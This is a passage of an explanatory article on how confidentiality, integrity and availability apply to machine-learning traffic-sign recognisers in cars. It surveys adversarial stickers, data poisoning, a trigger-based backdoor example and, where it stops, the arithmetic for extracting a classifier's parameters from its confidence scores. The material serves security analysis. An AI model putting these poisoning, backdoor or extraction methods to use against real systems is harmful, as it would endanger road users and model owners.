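# Confidentiality, integrity and availability for machine-learning models: attacks on a car's traffic-sign recogniser

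## How a car reads traffic signs, and what the three security properties mean

Information security is the practice of protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from people who have no right to read it, change it or cut off access to it. Its three classic aims are confidentiality, integrity and availability, known together as the CIA triad. Researchers have since applied these aims to machine-learning models, their training data and their outputs. A car's traffic-sign recogniser, which finds and identifies road signs in camera images, is a good example to study because millions of cars have one and the signs it reads stand unguarded at the roadside.

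### The three properties

The triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability goes back to the Anderson Report, a 1972 study of computer security for the US Air Force. Steve Lipner coined the abbreviation CIA around 1986. US federal law now defines each property (U.S. Code, 2011). A bank account can illustrate all three.

Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". A stranger who reads the account statement breaches it, even if the stranger changes nothing and the owner never finds out. The definition covers personal privacy and proprietary information, such as trade secrets. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", so someone who swaps the account number on a standing payment breaches it. The statute counts authenticity as part of integrity, so a forged payment order is also a breach. Availability means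 "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". Criminals who flood the bank's website with requests until customers cannot log in breach availability without reading or altering any data.

Each property has a corresponding loss. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines a loss of confidentiality as "the unauthorized disclosure of information". The definition doesn't specify how the disclosure happens, so a careless clerk can cause a loss of confidentiality as well as a thief can.

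### From the camera to the dashboard

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h while a camera on its windscreen photographs the road ahead 25 times a second. The camera is typically near or behind the rear-view mirror (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*). The car travels a little over half a metre between frames. The sign first appears as a reddish smudge perhaps fifteen pixels across, and by the last frames it is a large octagon, often with motion blur.

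*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) splits a vehicle's vision system into four stages: sensing, data processing, perception and output. The camera does the sensing. In data processing, software turns the camera's raw readings into a clean colour image and, if the car has other kinds of sensor, aligns the image with their measurements.

The machine learning is in the perception stage, which detects, classifies and tracks signs. Detection finds any signs in the frame and draws a rectangle around each. For classification, the software cuts out the rectangle, scales it to a fixed size and passes it to the sign classifier, a model that can output only the sign types on its list. Tracking then links the rectangles from successive frames, so that forty detections of the same stop sign count as one sign and a false detection in a single frame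 can be discarded.

A single program can do the work of both detector and classifier. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, distinguish one-stage detectors such as YOLO, which are faster, from two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which are more accurate. A one-stage detector produces the rectangle and the sign type in a single pass, while a two-stage detector first proposes regions that may hold a sign and then classifies each region. Either design can fail to find a stop sign, or find it and misclassify it.

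The simplest systems display a stop symbol in the instrument cluster, on the infotainment screen or in a head-up display, and leave the driver to respond. A more automated car adds the sign to a list of detected objects, each with a position and a class label, and planning software uses the list to decide whether to brake. The car also has to keep the detection in memory for a while, because the camera loses sight of a sign before the car reaches it. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary object tracking typically holds a detection for less than three seconds. The commercial cars they tested kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it, a design they call spatial memorisation.

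### Training, scores and confidence

A car's traffic-sign recogniser learns what a stop sign looks like instead of following hand-written rules. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that machine learning relies on implicit rules that come from the statistical analysis of large collections of data. In a neural network, these rules are parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that multiply and combine the pixel values layer by layer to produce one score per class. Training sets the parameters, and inference applies the finished model to new images with the parameters fixed.

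A classifier with three classes is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the classes be stop, give way and a 30 km/h limit, and suppose that for one image the last layer yields the scores 4, 2 and 1. The highest score wins, so the answer is stop. To turn the scores into something like percentages, most classifiers apply the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score $z_i$ and divides by the total:

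$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here the three powers are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. The model's confidence is therefore 84.4% for stop, 11.4% for give way and 4.2% for the speed limit.

During training, each image carries a label with the right answer. The training program computes a penalty from the model's confidence in that answer, commonly the negative logarithm of the confidence. For the image above, the penalty is −ln 0.844, or about 0.17. If the confidence in "stop" had been only 20%, the penalty would have been 1.61. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the penalty, moves each one a small step in that direction, and goes on to the next images.

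The formula does not guarantee that the confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. Doubling the three scores to 8, 4 and 2 raises the confidence in stop to 98%, although the ranking has not changed. The percentages must also add up to 100, so this classifier divides 100% among stop, give way and 30 km/h even when the picture shows a no-entry sign or a dustbin lid.

A real sign classifier works the same way on a larger scale. *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describes several entries in a 2011 German competition. The winner was a committee of neural networks, each of which took a colour image of 48 by 48 pixels and produced 43 scores. The layer sizes imply roughly 1.5 million parameters per network. Training each network took about 25 passes through the images and two hours, and training the whole committee took about fifty hours.

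### The two public datasets

The images from that competition, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), became standard material for experiments on sign classifiers, including attacks on them. Stallkamp and colleagues took the images from about ten hours of daylight video they recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010. The set holds 51,840 images in 43 classes, with 12,630 reserved for testing, and shows a little over 1,700 physical signs. Driving past a sign produced about 5 to 250 frames, many of them nearly identical, so the team kept 30 per sign. They put all 30 in either the training set or the test set, so that a model couldn't do well in the test by memorising details of a particular sign, such as a dent or the tree behind it.

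The winning committee classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, making about 68 mistakes. Human test subjects averaged 98.84%, and the best of them reached 99.22%. More than 15% of the committee's errors came from one physical sign, a yellow right-of-way diamond whose centre had washed out in overexposed frames. People had no trouble with that shape. Most of their mistakes were misread digits on small, blurry speed-limit signs.

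These scores measure only classification. Every GTSRB image already has a sign in the middle, with a thin border around it, so a score of 99.46% does not show how often the same network would find a sign in a full street scene, let alone at night. The people in the comparison also saw only cropped images, without the context they would have had while driving.

The American counterpart is UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, which covers 47 US sign types with 7,855 annotations on 6,610 video frames. It is much smaller than GTSRB and more varied. The frames come from different cameras, some in colour and some in greyscale, and the signs range from 6 by 6 to 167 by 168 pixels. But LISA has whole frames, and each annotation gives the sign's position and records whether something partly covers it, so researchers can use the dataset for detection as well as classification. Results on one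 dataset do not necessarily carry over to the other, because the signs differ in design. For example, a German speed limit sign is a disc with a red rim, while an American one is a white rectangle with black lettering.

### Sign recognition in cars on sale

Sign recognition is now common in new cars. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that 13 use windscreen cameras to recognise signs. European Union law has also encouraged the use of sign recognition. Intelligent speed assistance became mandatory for new models in July 2022 and for all new cars sold from July 2024, under the timetable in the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. The Commission's technical rules require the system to inform the driver of the speed limit and either warn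 a driver who exceeds it or control the speed.

The same rules also allow the car to get the limit from electronic map data and signals from roadside infrastructure, and in practice the map and camera each supply limits the other misses. A map still holds the limit when a lorry hides the sign, or where the limit follows from the type of road and no sign displays the number. The camera picks up roadworks and changes since the last map update. When the two give different limits, the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021) give a real sign with a number on it precedence over any other information in the vehicle. That is sensible for roadworks, but it also means that a fake sign, if the recogniser accepts it, could override a map that was right.

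How well these systems work in ordinary driving depends on how accuracy is measured. *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink*, in Bodyshop Magazine, describes tests of three cars in real traffic by Thatcham, a British vehicle-safety centre. By distance driven, the measure regulators use, the worst car was 91% accurate and the best 98%. At the points where the limit changes, the same two cars were 74% and 90% accurate. Long stretches with an unchanging limit raise the first figure, and the second is closer to what a driver needs. The gap also matters for the study of attacks, because it shows how often a recogniser can fail when nobody is interfering.

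Safety raters have begun to score the systems that tell drivers the speed limit. A draft protocol from Euro NCAP (2024), the European car-safety rating programme, gives these systems up to 12 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance, including up to 4 for accuracy. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026) sets out how to test and rate them.

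More automated cars can act on signs themselves. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) performs most driving tasks while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) describes a test by Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, over three days and about 400 km in July 2026. The car's screen showed that the system had recognised 30 km/h signs, but it often displayed a limit of 50. The car went too fast on most of the 30 km/h stretches around Brussels, at 44 km/h on average. Johanna.be has an interest in the result, and Tesla maintains that its cars do not speed excessively and keep pace with surrounding traffic. The cause of the mismatch is unclear, but if the group's observation is right, the error arose after the classifier had recognised the sign,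 so no accuracy test of the classifier would have caught it.

Robotaxis carry the most sensors. By Gupta and Passerone's count, Waymo's current system has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units (laser scanners that measure distance) and 6 radars, while a Tesla has 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar. The extra hardware gives limited help with reading signs. Lidar and radar measure where things are and how fast they move, and the survey lists traffic-sign recognition only under the camera.

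### What an attacker knows, and where an attacker can act

Security researchers sort attacks on a model by how much the attacker knows about it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters. Training calculates how each parameter should change to make the penalty smaller. The attacker can use the same kind of calculation to find how each pixel should change to make the penalty larger.

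In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals and can at most feed in images and observe the output. In the three-class example, an online service might return all three percentages or just the word "stop", while someone sitting in a car sees only whether a symbol appears on the dashboard. Wang and colleagues treat black-box access as the realistic assumption for cars on the market, since manufacturers keep their systems closed and no effective general method exists for reverse-engineering them. Attackers usually get around this with a transfer attack, in which they design the altered sign using a publicly available model and hope that it also works on the one in the car.

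The second thing to settle is where the attacker gets in. Following a sign recogniser from its first training image to the dashboard gives six places:

| Place | What the attacker touches | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Images and their labels, before training | A way to contribute to the dataset or edit it |
| Training | The training program, or a ready-made model from a supplier | Privileged access, or a position in the supply chain |
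| Stored model | The file of parameters, at the manufacturer or in the car | Privileged access |
| Road scene | The sign, or the light that falls on it | Presence at the roadside |
| Camera | The lens, the sensor or the connection behind it | Line of sight, or access to the car's hardware or network |
| Output | The class and confidence on their way to the display or planner | A way to observe the results or alter them |

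Gupta and Passerone use broader categories, grouping attacks into those on data, on models and on inputs, and treat a false output as the result of an attack earlier in the process. This works for errors but fits less well when the attacker only wants to learn something, because the output is then what the attacker wants.

The places differ widely in what an attacker needs. The same survey rates the capability needed to attack the camera as low, giving a printed patch as its example, and the access needed as a line of sight. Changing the stored parameters requires privileged access to the manufacturer's systems or the car's. Attackers with more access also tend to know more about the model. Someone who can rewrite the parameter file can also read it, while someone at the roadside with a printed patch usually works without knowledge of the model's internals.

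## How the three properties are extended to models and training data

A sign classifier's parameters are stored in a file, so the usual definitions of the three properties already cover some attacks on it. An attacker who copies the file breaches confidentiality, and one who deletes it breaches availability. Other attacks have no equivalent for data such as a bank account record. An outsider can build a working copy of a model by sending it ordinary images and recording its answers. A sticker on a stop sign can make a model misread the sign, even if nobody has tampered with the model. Security researchers have broadened the three properties to cover such attacks, but they have not agreed on the definitions, so how some of the best-known attacks on sign recognition are classified depends on which definition is used.

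### An early full statement

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the security of machine learning, ties each property to particular assets. An attacker breaches confidentiality by exposing the model's structure or parameters, which may be valuable intellectual property, or its training data, such as patients' records. An attack on integrity induces outputs or behaviour "of the adversary's choosing". Availability concerns access to "meaningful model outputs" or to the features of the system. Requiring the outputs to be meaningful broadens availability considerably, because an attack that makes a recogniser answer "stop" to every sign then violates it even if the answers arrive on time.

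One of the survey's examples is a car that reads traffic signs. If an attacker makes the vision system misread a sign so that the car accelerates, integrity has failed. If an attacker shows self-driving cars something that forces them to stop at once, and this halts motorway traffic, availability has failed. In both cases the attacker tampers with what the camera sees. Papernot and colleagues pair integrity with availability because both concern outputs and attackers undermine both in similar ways. They add privacy as a fourth property and pair it with confidentiality, because both concern what an attacker can learn about the model or its training data.

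They also remark that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation". A classifier on its own is a mathematical function, which always returns the same scores for the same image. Whether the answer arrives in time depends on the processor, the camera and how soon the car needs it. At 50 km/h a car covers about 28 metres in two seconds, so a two-second delay can make a correct answer useless even though the model's parameters haven't changed. Integrity does make sense for the model alone, because a wrong class is wrong on any processor.

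The difference between model and system also matters for confidence scores. Papernot and colleagues mention intrusion detectors that raise an alarm only above a set confidence. A dashboard might likewise show the stop symbol only when confidence is at least 80%. The earlier three-class example gave 84.4% for "stop". If an attacker lowers that to 75%, the classifier still answers "stop", but the dashboard doesn't show the symbol, so the sign is unavailable to the driver even though the model is still available.

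### Privacy as a fourth property

Confidentiality protects the owner of a model, such as a trading firm that wants to keep its parameters secret, while privacy protects the people whose records went into the training data. A car manufacturer that chose to publish its sign classifier's parameters would give up their confidentiality, but it would still have to protect the privacy of a cyclist whose face appears in the training images.

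Much of the field nevertheless uses "privacy" for both kinds of leak. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) put every leak under "privacy compromise", including leaks of a model's weights or architecture that reveal nothing about any person. They acknowledge that the traditional cybersecurity term is confidentiality, but say they are following the usage of researchers in the area. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a recent survey, does the same. Even Papernot and colleagues are inconsistent, since their table of attacks on finished models has main columns only for integrity and privacy, and puts model theft under privacy.

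Vassilev and colleagues point out that cryptographic methods can protect the training data and parameters throughout training, but that people who later query the finished model may still extract information about the data. If they do, the people in the images lose some privacy even though nobody opened the dataset without permission. This is a good reason to distinguish privacy from confidentiality in the ordinary sense of access control, which was maintained.

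### Later definitions

Spam filtering strongly influenced the field's vocabulary. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research, describes an integrity violation as evading detection without disturbing normal operation, and an availability violation as damage to the normal functions that legitimate users rely on. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) gives a simpler rule based on the type of error, in which false negatives breach integrity and an overload of false positives breaches availability. This rule suits a spam filter because one spam message that gets through doesn't affect other people's mail, but a filter that blocks hundreds of legitimate messages is unusable.

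The rule does not carry over well to other systems, because the effect of a false positive depends on what the system does with a positive. Papernot and colleagues count false positives in face recognition as attacks on integrity, since they let an impostor in. A sign recogniser's false positive might halt the car if it reports a stop sign, or speed the car up if it reports an 80 km/h limit.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue written at Microsoft and Harvard, defines all three properties in terms of authorisation, an approach familiar to system administrators. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access the data, algorithm and model. Integrity means that the system "can be modified only by authorized parties". Availability means that authorised parties can access the system.

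Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, use a broader definition of integrity in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*. Data must be "complete and correct and have not been tampered with". Their example of an integrity attack makes an AI system produce specific wrong outputs, and their example of an availability attack makes a spam filter block legitimate messages. They acknowledge in a footnote that these uses differ slightly from the usual meanings, but they keep both terms because the research community uses them. They also note that common availability attacks result from a "large-scale violation of integrity" in the system's outputs.

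Vassilev and colleagues follow US law more closely. They define an availability breakdown as a disruption of other people's "timely and reliable access" to the system's services, a phrase from the statute. An integrity violation forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce the predictions the attacker wants. Both definitions require deliberate interference, and the taxonomy excludes accidental flaws. NIST's older definition of a loss of confidentiality had no such condition, so it also covered disclosure by a careless clerk.

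In their survey of vehicle vision systems, Gupta and Passerone rate eight kinds of attack as having a direct impact, an indirect impact or "no identified impact" on each property. They keep the word confidentiality and place attacks on training-data privacy under it. Of the 24 ratings, nine are direct and two indirect. The only impact they identify on availability is an indirect one from evasion attacks, which alter the input to a finished model.

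The five versions classify three attacks on a sign classifier as follows.

| Version | A sticker changes the answer | Poisoning ruins accuracy on all signs | Someone copies the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Integrity | Integrity, or availability if it goes far enough | Confidentiality, in places privacy |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Integrity, against their own definition | Integrity | Confidentiality |
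| Berghoff and colleagues | Integrity | Availability, through many integrity failures | Largely outside the article's scope |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
| Gupta and Passerone | Integrity, indirectly availability | Integrity in the table, availability in the text | Confidentiality |

### A sticker on a stop sign

Every version in the table classifies the sticker as an integrity attack, but not all the definitions support that. Researchers call a doctored sign an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model gets it wrong though a person would not. Siva Kumar and colleagues list physical adversarial examples as integrity failures, but also record that they violate no traditional notion of access or authorisation. The same is true of seven of the eleven deliberate attacks in their catalogue, including this one. They write of altered images in general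 that "it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system", because the attacker needs no special privileges and submits an image just as a legitimate user would.

Their definition of integrity, however, is about unauthorised modification of the machine-learning system, and a sticker leaves the whole system unmodified, including its parameters, code and connection to the camera. Taken literally, the definition excludes this attack, even though the catalogue lists it.

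The definition could cover the sticker if the street counted as part of the system, since defacing a road sign is generally illegal and the sticker would then be an unauthorised change. But leaves, snow and faded paint would also be unauthorised changes, because the camera photographs them too and nobody authorises them. The US statute's phrase "improper information modification" fits slightly better, because a road sign is information that an authority has put up. However, human drivers can still read the word STOP on a sign with a well-made sticker, so for them the information has not changed.

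Definitions based on outputs avoid this problem. If the attacker chose the wrong answer and got it, integrity has failed, whatever the attacker touched. But somebody has to decide which wrong answers count. Even the winner of the German competition made mistakes on the test images with no attacker present. Those mistakes look like integrity failures under Berghoff and colleagues' requirement that data be correct, but not under Vassilev and colleagues' definition, because nobody interfered.

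Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* that certifiers must redesign confidentiality, integrity and availability for machine learning. They split integrity into three parts: training data that nobody can alter, a sound training process and a tamper-proof model file. Resistance to manipulated inputs, such as a traffic sign with a sticker on it, falls mainly under a separate property, robustness. The two properties overlap somewhat, since they also give adversarial training, a defence in which developers train the model on attack examples, as an example of process integrity.

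Their worked example shows why the separation is useful. They found no poisoned samples in a malware detector's training set, but the training process used neither of the two hardening techniques they looked for. When they altered malware to evade the detector, it classified every sample as harmless. A model with clean training data can fail completely against altered inputs, so evidence that nobody has tampered with a traffic-sign recogniser's training data does little to show whether stickers on a sign would fool it.

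A manufacturer's choice of definition therefore affects what it checks. If integrity means that a model is changed only with authorisation, the natural controls are access rights, digital signatures and file fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a public collection of ready-made models in which one file's fingerprint did not match the published one and 22 models had no fingerprint. A fingerprint check can catch a swapped file, but an unchanged file would pass even if the model misread doctored signs. Only tests with altered signs would find that weakness.

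*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes testing the whole system instead of just the model, and judging an attack by whether it makes the system violate an operational objective, such as an automated car stopping at stop signs. A sticker that makes the car drive through the junction without stopping would succeed by that standard, but one that fools the classifier in two frames out of forty would probably fail, because tracking can discard isolated errors. This standard is closer to what matters on the road, but a tester needs a whole car to apply it.

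### Four assets against three properties

The definitions differ in their wording and in the assets they cover. Read strictly, Papernot and colleagues' definitions cover only the confidentiality of the training data and the model, and the integrity and availability of the outputs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) applies integrity to the input data and the model as well as the output, and extends confidentiality to users' data. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, requires data and systems to stay "authentic and uncorrupted throughout their lifecycle", which covers the training data and the stored model.

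The table below sets four assets of a sign recogniser against the three properties, giving twelve cells. Each example is in the row of the asset that loses the property, which may not be where the attacker acts. The sticker is in the output row because the camera records the altered sign accurately but the classifier's answer is wrong.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
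| Training data | An outsider works out that a certain street photograph was in the training set | An insider relabels some stop signs as speed limits | Ransomware locks the image archive before a planned retraining |
| Model | A competitor obtains the parameters | Someone swaps the parameter file for a doctored one | Broad poisoning leaves a model that runs but misreads most signs (disputed) |
| Input | An eavesdropper copies the camera images and sees who was on the pavement | A device between the camera and the classifier alters the images | A bright lamp washes out the camera's view of the sign |
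| Output | Someone reads a log of recognised signs and reconstructs the car's route | A sticker makes the classifier report a speed limit instead of a stop sign | Extra computation delays the answer until the car has passed the sign |

Privacy needs no separate column here, although it differs from confidentiality. The street photograph, the camera images and the log can all reveal information about people. Theft of the parameters mainly puts the company's investment at risk, unless the thief can use them to recover information about the training images.

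A single attack can also fall into several cells. The insider who relabels stop signs breaches the integrity of the training data immediately, and that of the output perhaps a year later, when a car misreads a sign. A competitor who copies the parameters first breaches confidentiality, and the copy may later help someone design a sticker that makes a car misread a sign. An analyst who records only the first breach will underrate both attacks.

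### Can poisoning be an attack on availability?

The disputed cell concerns poisoning, which is the corruption of training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Gupta and Passerone's table gives poisoning a direct impact on integrity and no identified impact on availability. Their text describes something different. The attacker turns the training set $D$ into

$$D' = D \cup \Delta, \qquad |\Delta| \leq \epsilon$$

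where $\Delta$ stands for the injected, altered or mislabelled samples and $\epsilon$ is the largest number the attacker can manage. With that budget the attacker tries to make the trained model's errors as large as possible, either on a chosen subset of inputs or across a whole distribution of them. Gupta and Passerone call the across-the-board version an availability attack, and note that it typically requires access to more of the data. They mention availability attacks again under "logic corruption", their term for tampering with a model's parameters or structure, and the table again shows no availability impact.

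Siva Kumar and colleagues classify poisoning only as a failure of integrity, although they say its indiscriminate form has an effect like denial of service. Vassilev and colleagues are more consistent and list poisoning under both integrity and availability. Poisoning violates availability when it degrades the model on all samples, and integrity when it targets a few. Backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present, also count as integrity violations.

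Two imaginary classifiers are tested on the 12,630 images of the German benchmark and answer equally fast. The first has a backdoor that makes it misread stop signs carrying a yellow note, but it otherwise performs like the competition's winner, with about 68 mistakes. The second has been poisoned so heavily that it guesses at random among the 43 classes, getting about 294 images right and 12,336 wrong.

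If availability means only that an answer arrives, both classifiers are available and the table is correct. But the definition in US law also requires reliable use, and nobody can use or rely on the random classifier's guesses, so a sensible driver would switch it off. Berghoff and colleagues' footnote fits this case well, because the 12,336 integrity failures together amount to a loss of availability.

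No definition gives the number of errors at which one becomes the other, and the mathematics of learning offers no obvious threshold. Papernot and colleagues cite a classic result for an attacker who can modify a share $\beta$ of the training samples. For any learning algorithm to keep its error rate down to $\epsilon$, the share must satisfy

$$\beta \leq \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an error rate, not a number of samples. An error rate of 10% requires the share $\beta$ to be no more than about 9%, and an error rate of 1% requires it to be under 1%. The tolerable share rises smoothly with the error rate, so any line between a damaged classifier and an unusable one is a convention.

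The missing availability entry for poisoning looks like an oversight, or the result of a narrower reading of availability than the text uses. Gupta and Passerone give evasion an indirect availability impact because it can overload the vision system or disrupt its operation. Poisoning a recogniser so badly that the manufacturer has to disable it deserves at least the same rating. The omission matters because the availability column is otherwise nearly empty, and a manufacturer that set its priorities from the table alone would conclude that availability hardly matters. Gupta and Passerone list denial of service among the threats to a vision system's outputs, but none of their eight attacks is one.

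Separating the two kinds of poisoning is also useful in practice, because one is easier to detect. Vassilev and colleagues observe that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures, because accuracy falls so far. A manufacturer would notice the random classifier in its first test run, but would not discover the effect of the yellow note that way.

The reverse confusion can also occur. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes generative systems that, when overloaded, switch to a smaller model or stop looking up supporting documents instead of failing outright. Users see worse answers and suspect a quality problem when the cause is a shortage of computing capacity. One remedy it proposes is a service level that names the minimum model the provider must supply, which makes quality part of the availability commitment.

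### Are three properties too few?

The computer security researcher Donn Parker argued that the triad was too coarse. In 1998 he proposed six elements, now known as the Parkerian hexad, which he intended not to overlap: confidentiality, possession or control, integrity, authenticity, availability and utility. In his scheme, information has integrity if it is whole and unimpaired, even if it is incorrect, and authenticity if it is genuine and conforms to reality.

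The three additions, possession, utility and authenticity, all apply to a sign recogniser. If a thief steals a car's computer with an encrypted parameter file inside, the manufacturer has lost possession of the file, even though confidentiality still holds because the thief has not read it. If the recogniser passes "50", meaning km/h, to a display that expects miles per hour, the number is intact and on time but lacks utility. If someone puts a counterfeit 80 km/h sign at the roadside, the camera image is intact and the classifier is right to read "80", but the sign lacks authenticity because no road authority put it up.

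The counterfeit sign is a serious argument for Parker's hexad, because the model makes no mistake. Siva Kumar and colleagues' definition of integrity does not cover this case, since nobody has modified the system. The random classifier also fits the hexad more neatly than the triad, because it is available but useless, which is a loss of utility.

However, two of Parker's three additions, authenticity and utility, already fit within the triad as US law defines it. The law counts authenticity as part of integrity, and its definition of availability covers the use of information as well as access to it. The stolen computer is harder to classify, though most analysts would record it as a potential loss of confidentiality. The hexad mostly gives more specific names to losses that a careful user of the triad can already describe, and it doubles the grid from twelve cells to twenty-four.

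Recent proposals for AI add further properties, but not the same ones. *AI Security Map* (2025) adds explainability, output fairness, safety, accuracy, controllability and trustworthiness, none of which is on Parker's list. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds authenticity, but uses the word for whether people can identify an output as synthetic. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds "contextual security", which governs which instructions and documents an AI agent may take into account. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) proposes another extension for risks that arise when AI systems process and synthesise information. Berghoff and colleagues add many further aspects to the triad, including robustness and interpretability, and warn that the resulting set is neither complete nor unambiguous.

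Some of these additions are needed, because an agent that reads e-mail and acts on it faces dangers that a sign classifier does not. But a longer list brings more overlap. Trustworthiness, in the ordinary sense of the word, would overlap with almost everything else on the list. Overlap is already a problem in NIST's taxonomy. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) criticises it for giving model poisoning three separate identifiers, depending on the type of system and the attacker's objective, and says that such duplication can make the taxonomy harder for practitioners to use.

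The triad's main advantage is that people outside AI research already know it. When Siva Kumar and colleagues showed machine-learning failures to software developers and lawyers, their audience often matched them to familiar software attacks such as data theft. After trying out the catalogue with groups including 23 external partners, Microsoft began to require a threat model for the machine-learning systems its engineers build. NIST (2026) is now mapping the attacks in its taxonomy to its standard catalogue of security controls, so that organisations can build on protections they already have. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, which aims to make AI security rigorous, still calls the triad "the most meaningful notion" available.

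The arguments over the sticker and the random classifier came from loose definitions of integrity and availability, so adding more properties would not have settled them. Privacy has the strongest case for being a separate property, because it can fail while confidentiality holds. Authenticity has the next strongest case, at least for road signs, but it can stay under integrity as long as the analyst remembers to ask who put up the sign.

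### Safety and security

Safety is the property people most often ask to add, and it seems the most natural addition for a car, but it differs in kind from the others. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that safety work typically tries to prevent a system from harming the world around it, while security work tries to protect the system from malicious people. Safety engineers have traditionally worried about accidents rather than adversaries. The paper stresses that usage varies between communities, and some researchers treat one field as part of the other.

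A sign recogniser can have a safety failure, a security failure, or both. If snow covers a stop sign and the car drives on, only safety has failed. If someone works out which photographs were in the training set, security has failed, but no car behaves any differently. A sticker that sends a car through a junction is a failure of both, though on a disused road, where it endangers nobody, the same sticker is only a security failure.

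When security and safety both fail, security fails first. Qi and colleagues describe a causal chain in which an adversary compromises a property of the system, the system behaves abnormally, and its surroundings may then suffer. *AI Security Map* lists safety separately, but also finds that attacks often compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability first. This is a reason not to add safety to the grid as a fourth column. The other columns record what happened to information, and a safety column would record what happened to people afterwards, so most of its entries would repeat an integrity or availability failure from the same row.

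Leaving safety out is a drawback, though, because the triad contains no measure of harm. A misread parking sign and a misread stop sign are both integrity failures of the output, and the grid doesn't rank one above the other. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* holds that the triad can describe both safety and security problems, which may be true if the aim is only to classify failures. The snow-covered sign hardly fits at all if, as in NIST's taxonomy, a violation requires deliberate interference. Papernot and colleagues put safety outside the scope of their survey. Siva Kumar and colleagues include unintended failures but keep them in a separate table, where the affected property is always the "safety of the system". One of their examples comes from researchers who argued that a stop sign blown down by the wind is a more realistic danger than an attacker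 who sets out to fool the model.

That argument is about probability, which works differently in the two fields. Qi and colleagues note that a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times may occur every time for an attacker who controls the trigger. Suppose that low sun at a certain angle makes a recogniser misread one stop sign in a million. If the cars in a country pass ten million stop signs a day, a safety engineer can expect about ten misreadings a day, scattered across the country, and can judge whether that is tolerable. An attacker who reproduces the glare with a lamp can make every affected car misread the sign at a single junction, and records of past accidents would not have predicted this.

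## Copying the sign classifier

A car manufacturer has reason to keep its sign classifier's parameters confidential because a competitor who had them would avoid the expense of collecting images, labelling them and training a model. A copy can also help someone design a sign that the original misreads. Model extraction means obtaining a model's parameters, or a working imitation of the model, without permission. Its difficulty depends mostly on whether the attacker wants the parameters or an imitation, and on how much of the classifier's output the attacker can see.

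### Three aims

The most ambitious attackers try to recover the classifier's exact parameters. Less ambitious ones want an imitation that reads signs about as well as the original, even if its parameters differ. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* calls this functionality stealing and distinguishes it from architecture stealing, in which the attacker infers the number and type of the model's layers. Other attackers only want to learn enough about the classifier to fool it later.

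*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) measures a copy by its agreement with the original, which is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer. Agreement differs from accuracy, because a copy that corrects some of the original's mistakes is more accurate than the original but agrees with it less. Such a copy would suit a competitor but might not suit an attacker looking for the original's blind spots, although such attackers need surprisingly little agreement.

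### Solving for the parameters

Many online services return a confidence for every class, expressed as a percentage. Tramèr and colleagues showed that anyone who can send inputs to a simple model can use these percentages to work out its parameters. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. For each class, it multiplies every colour value in the image by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. Softmax then turns the scores into percentages.

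Softmax conceals the scores but not the differences between them. In the earlier three-class example, scores of 4, 2 and 1 gave confidences of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Dividing 84.4 by 4.2 and taking the natural logarithm gives 3, which is the difference between the first score and the last. In general, for classes $i$ and $k$,

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_k} = z_i - z_k = (w_i - w_k)\cdot x + (b_i - b_k)$$

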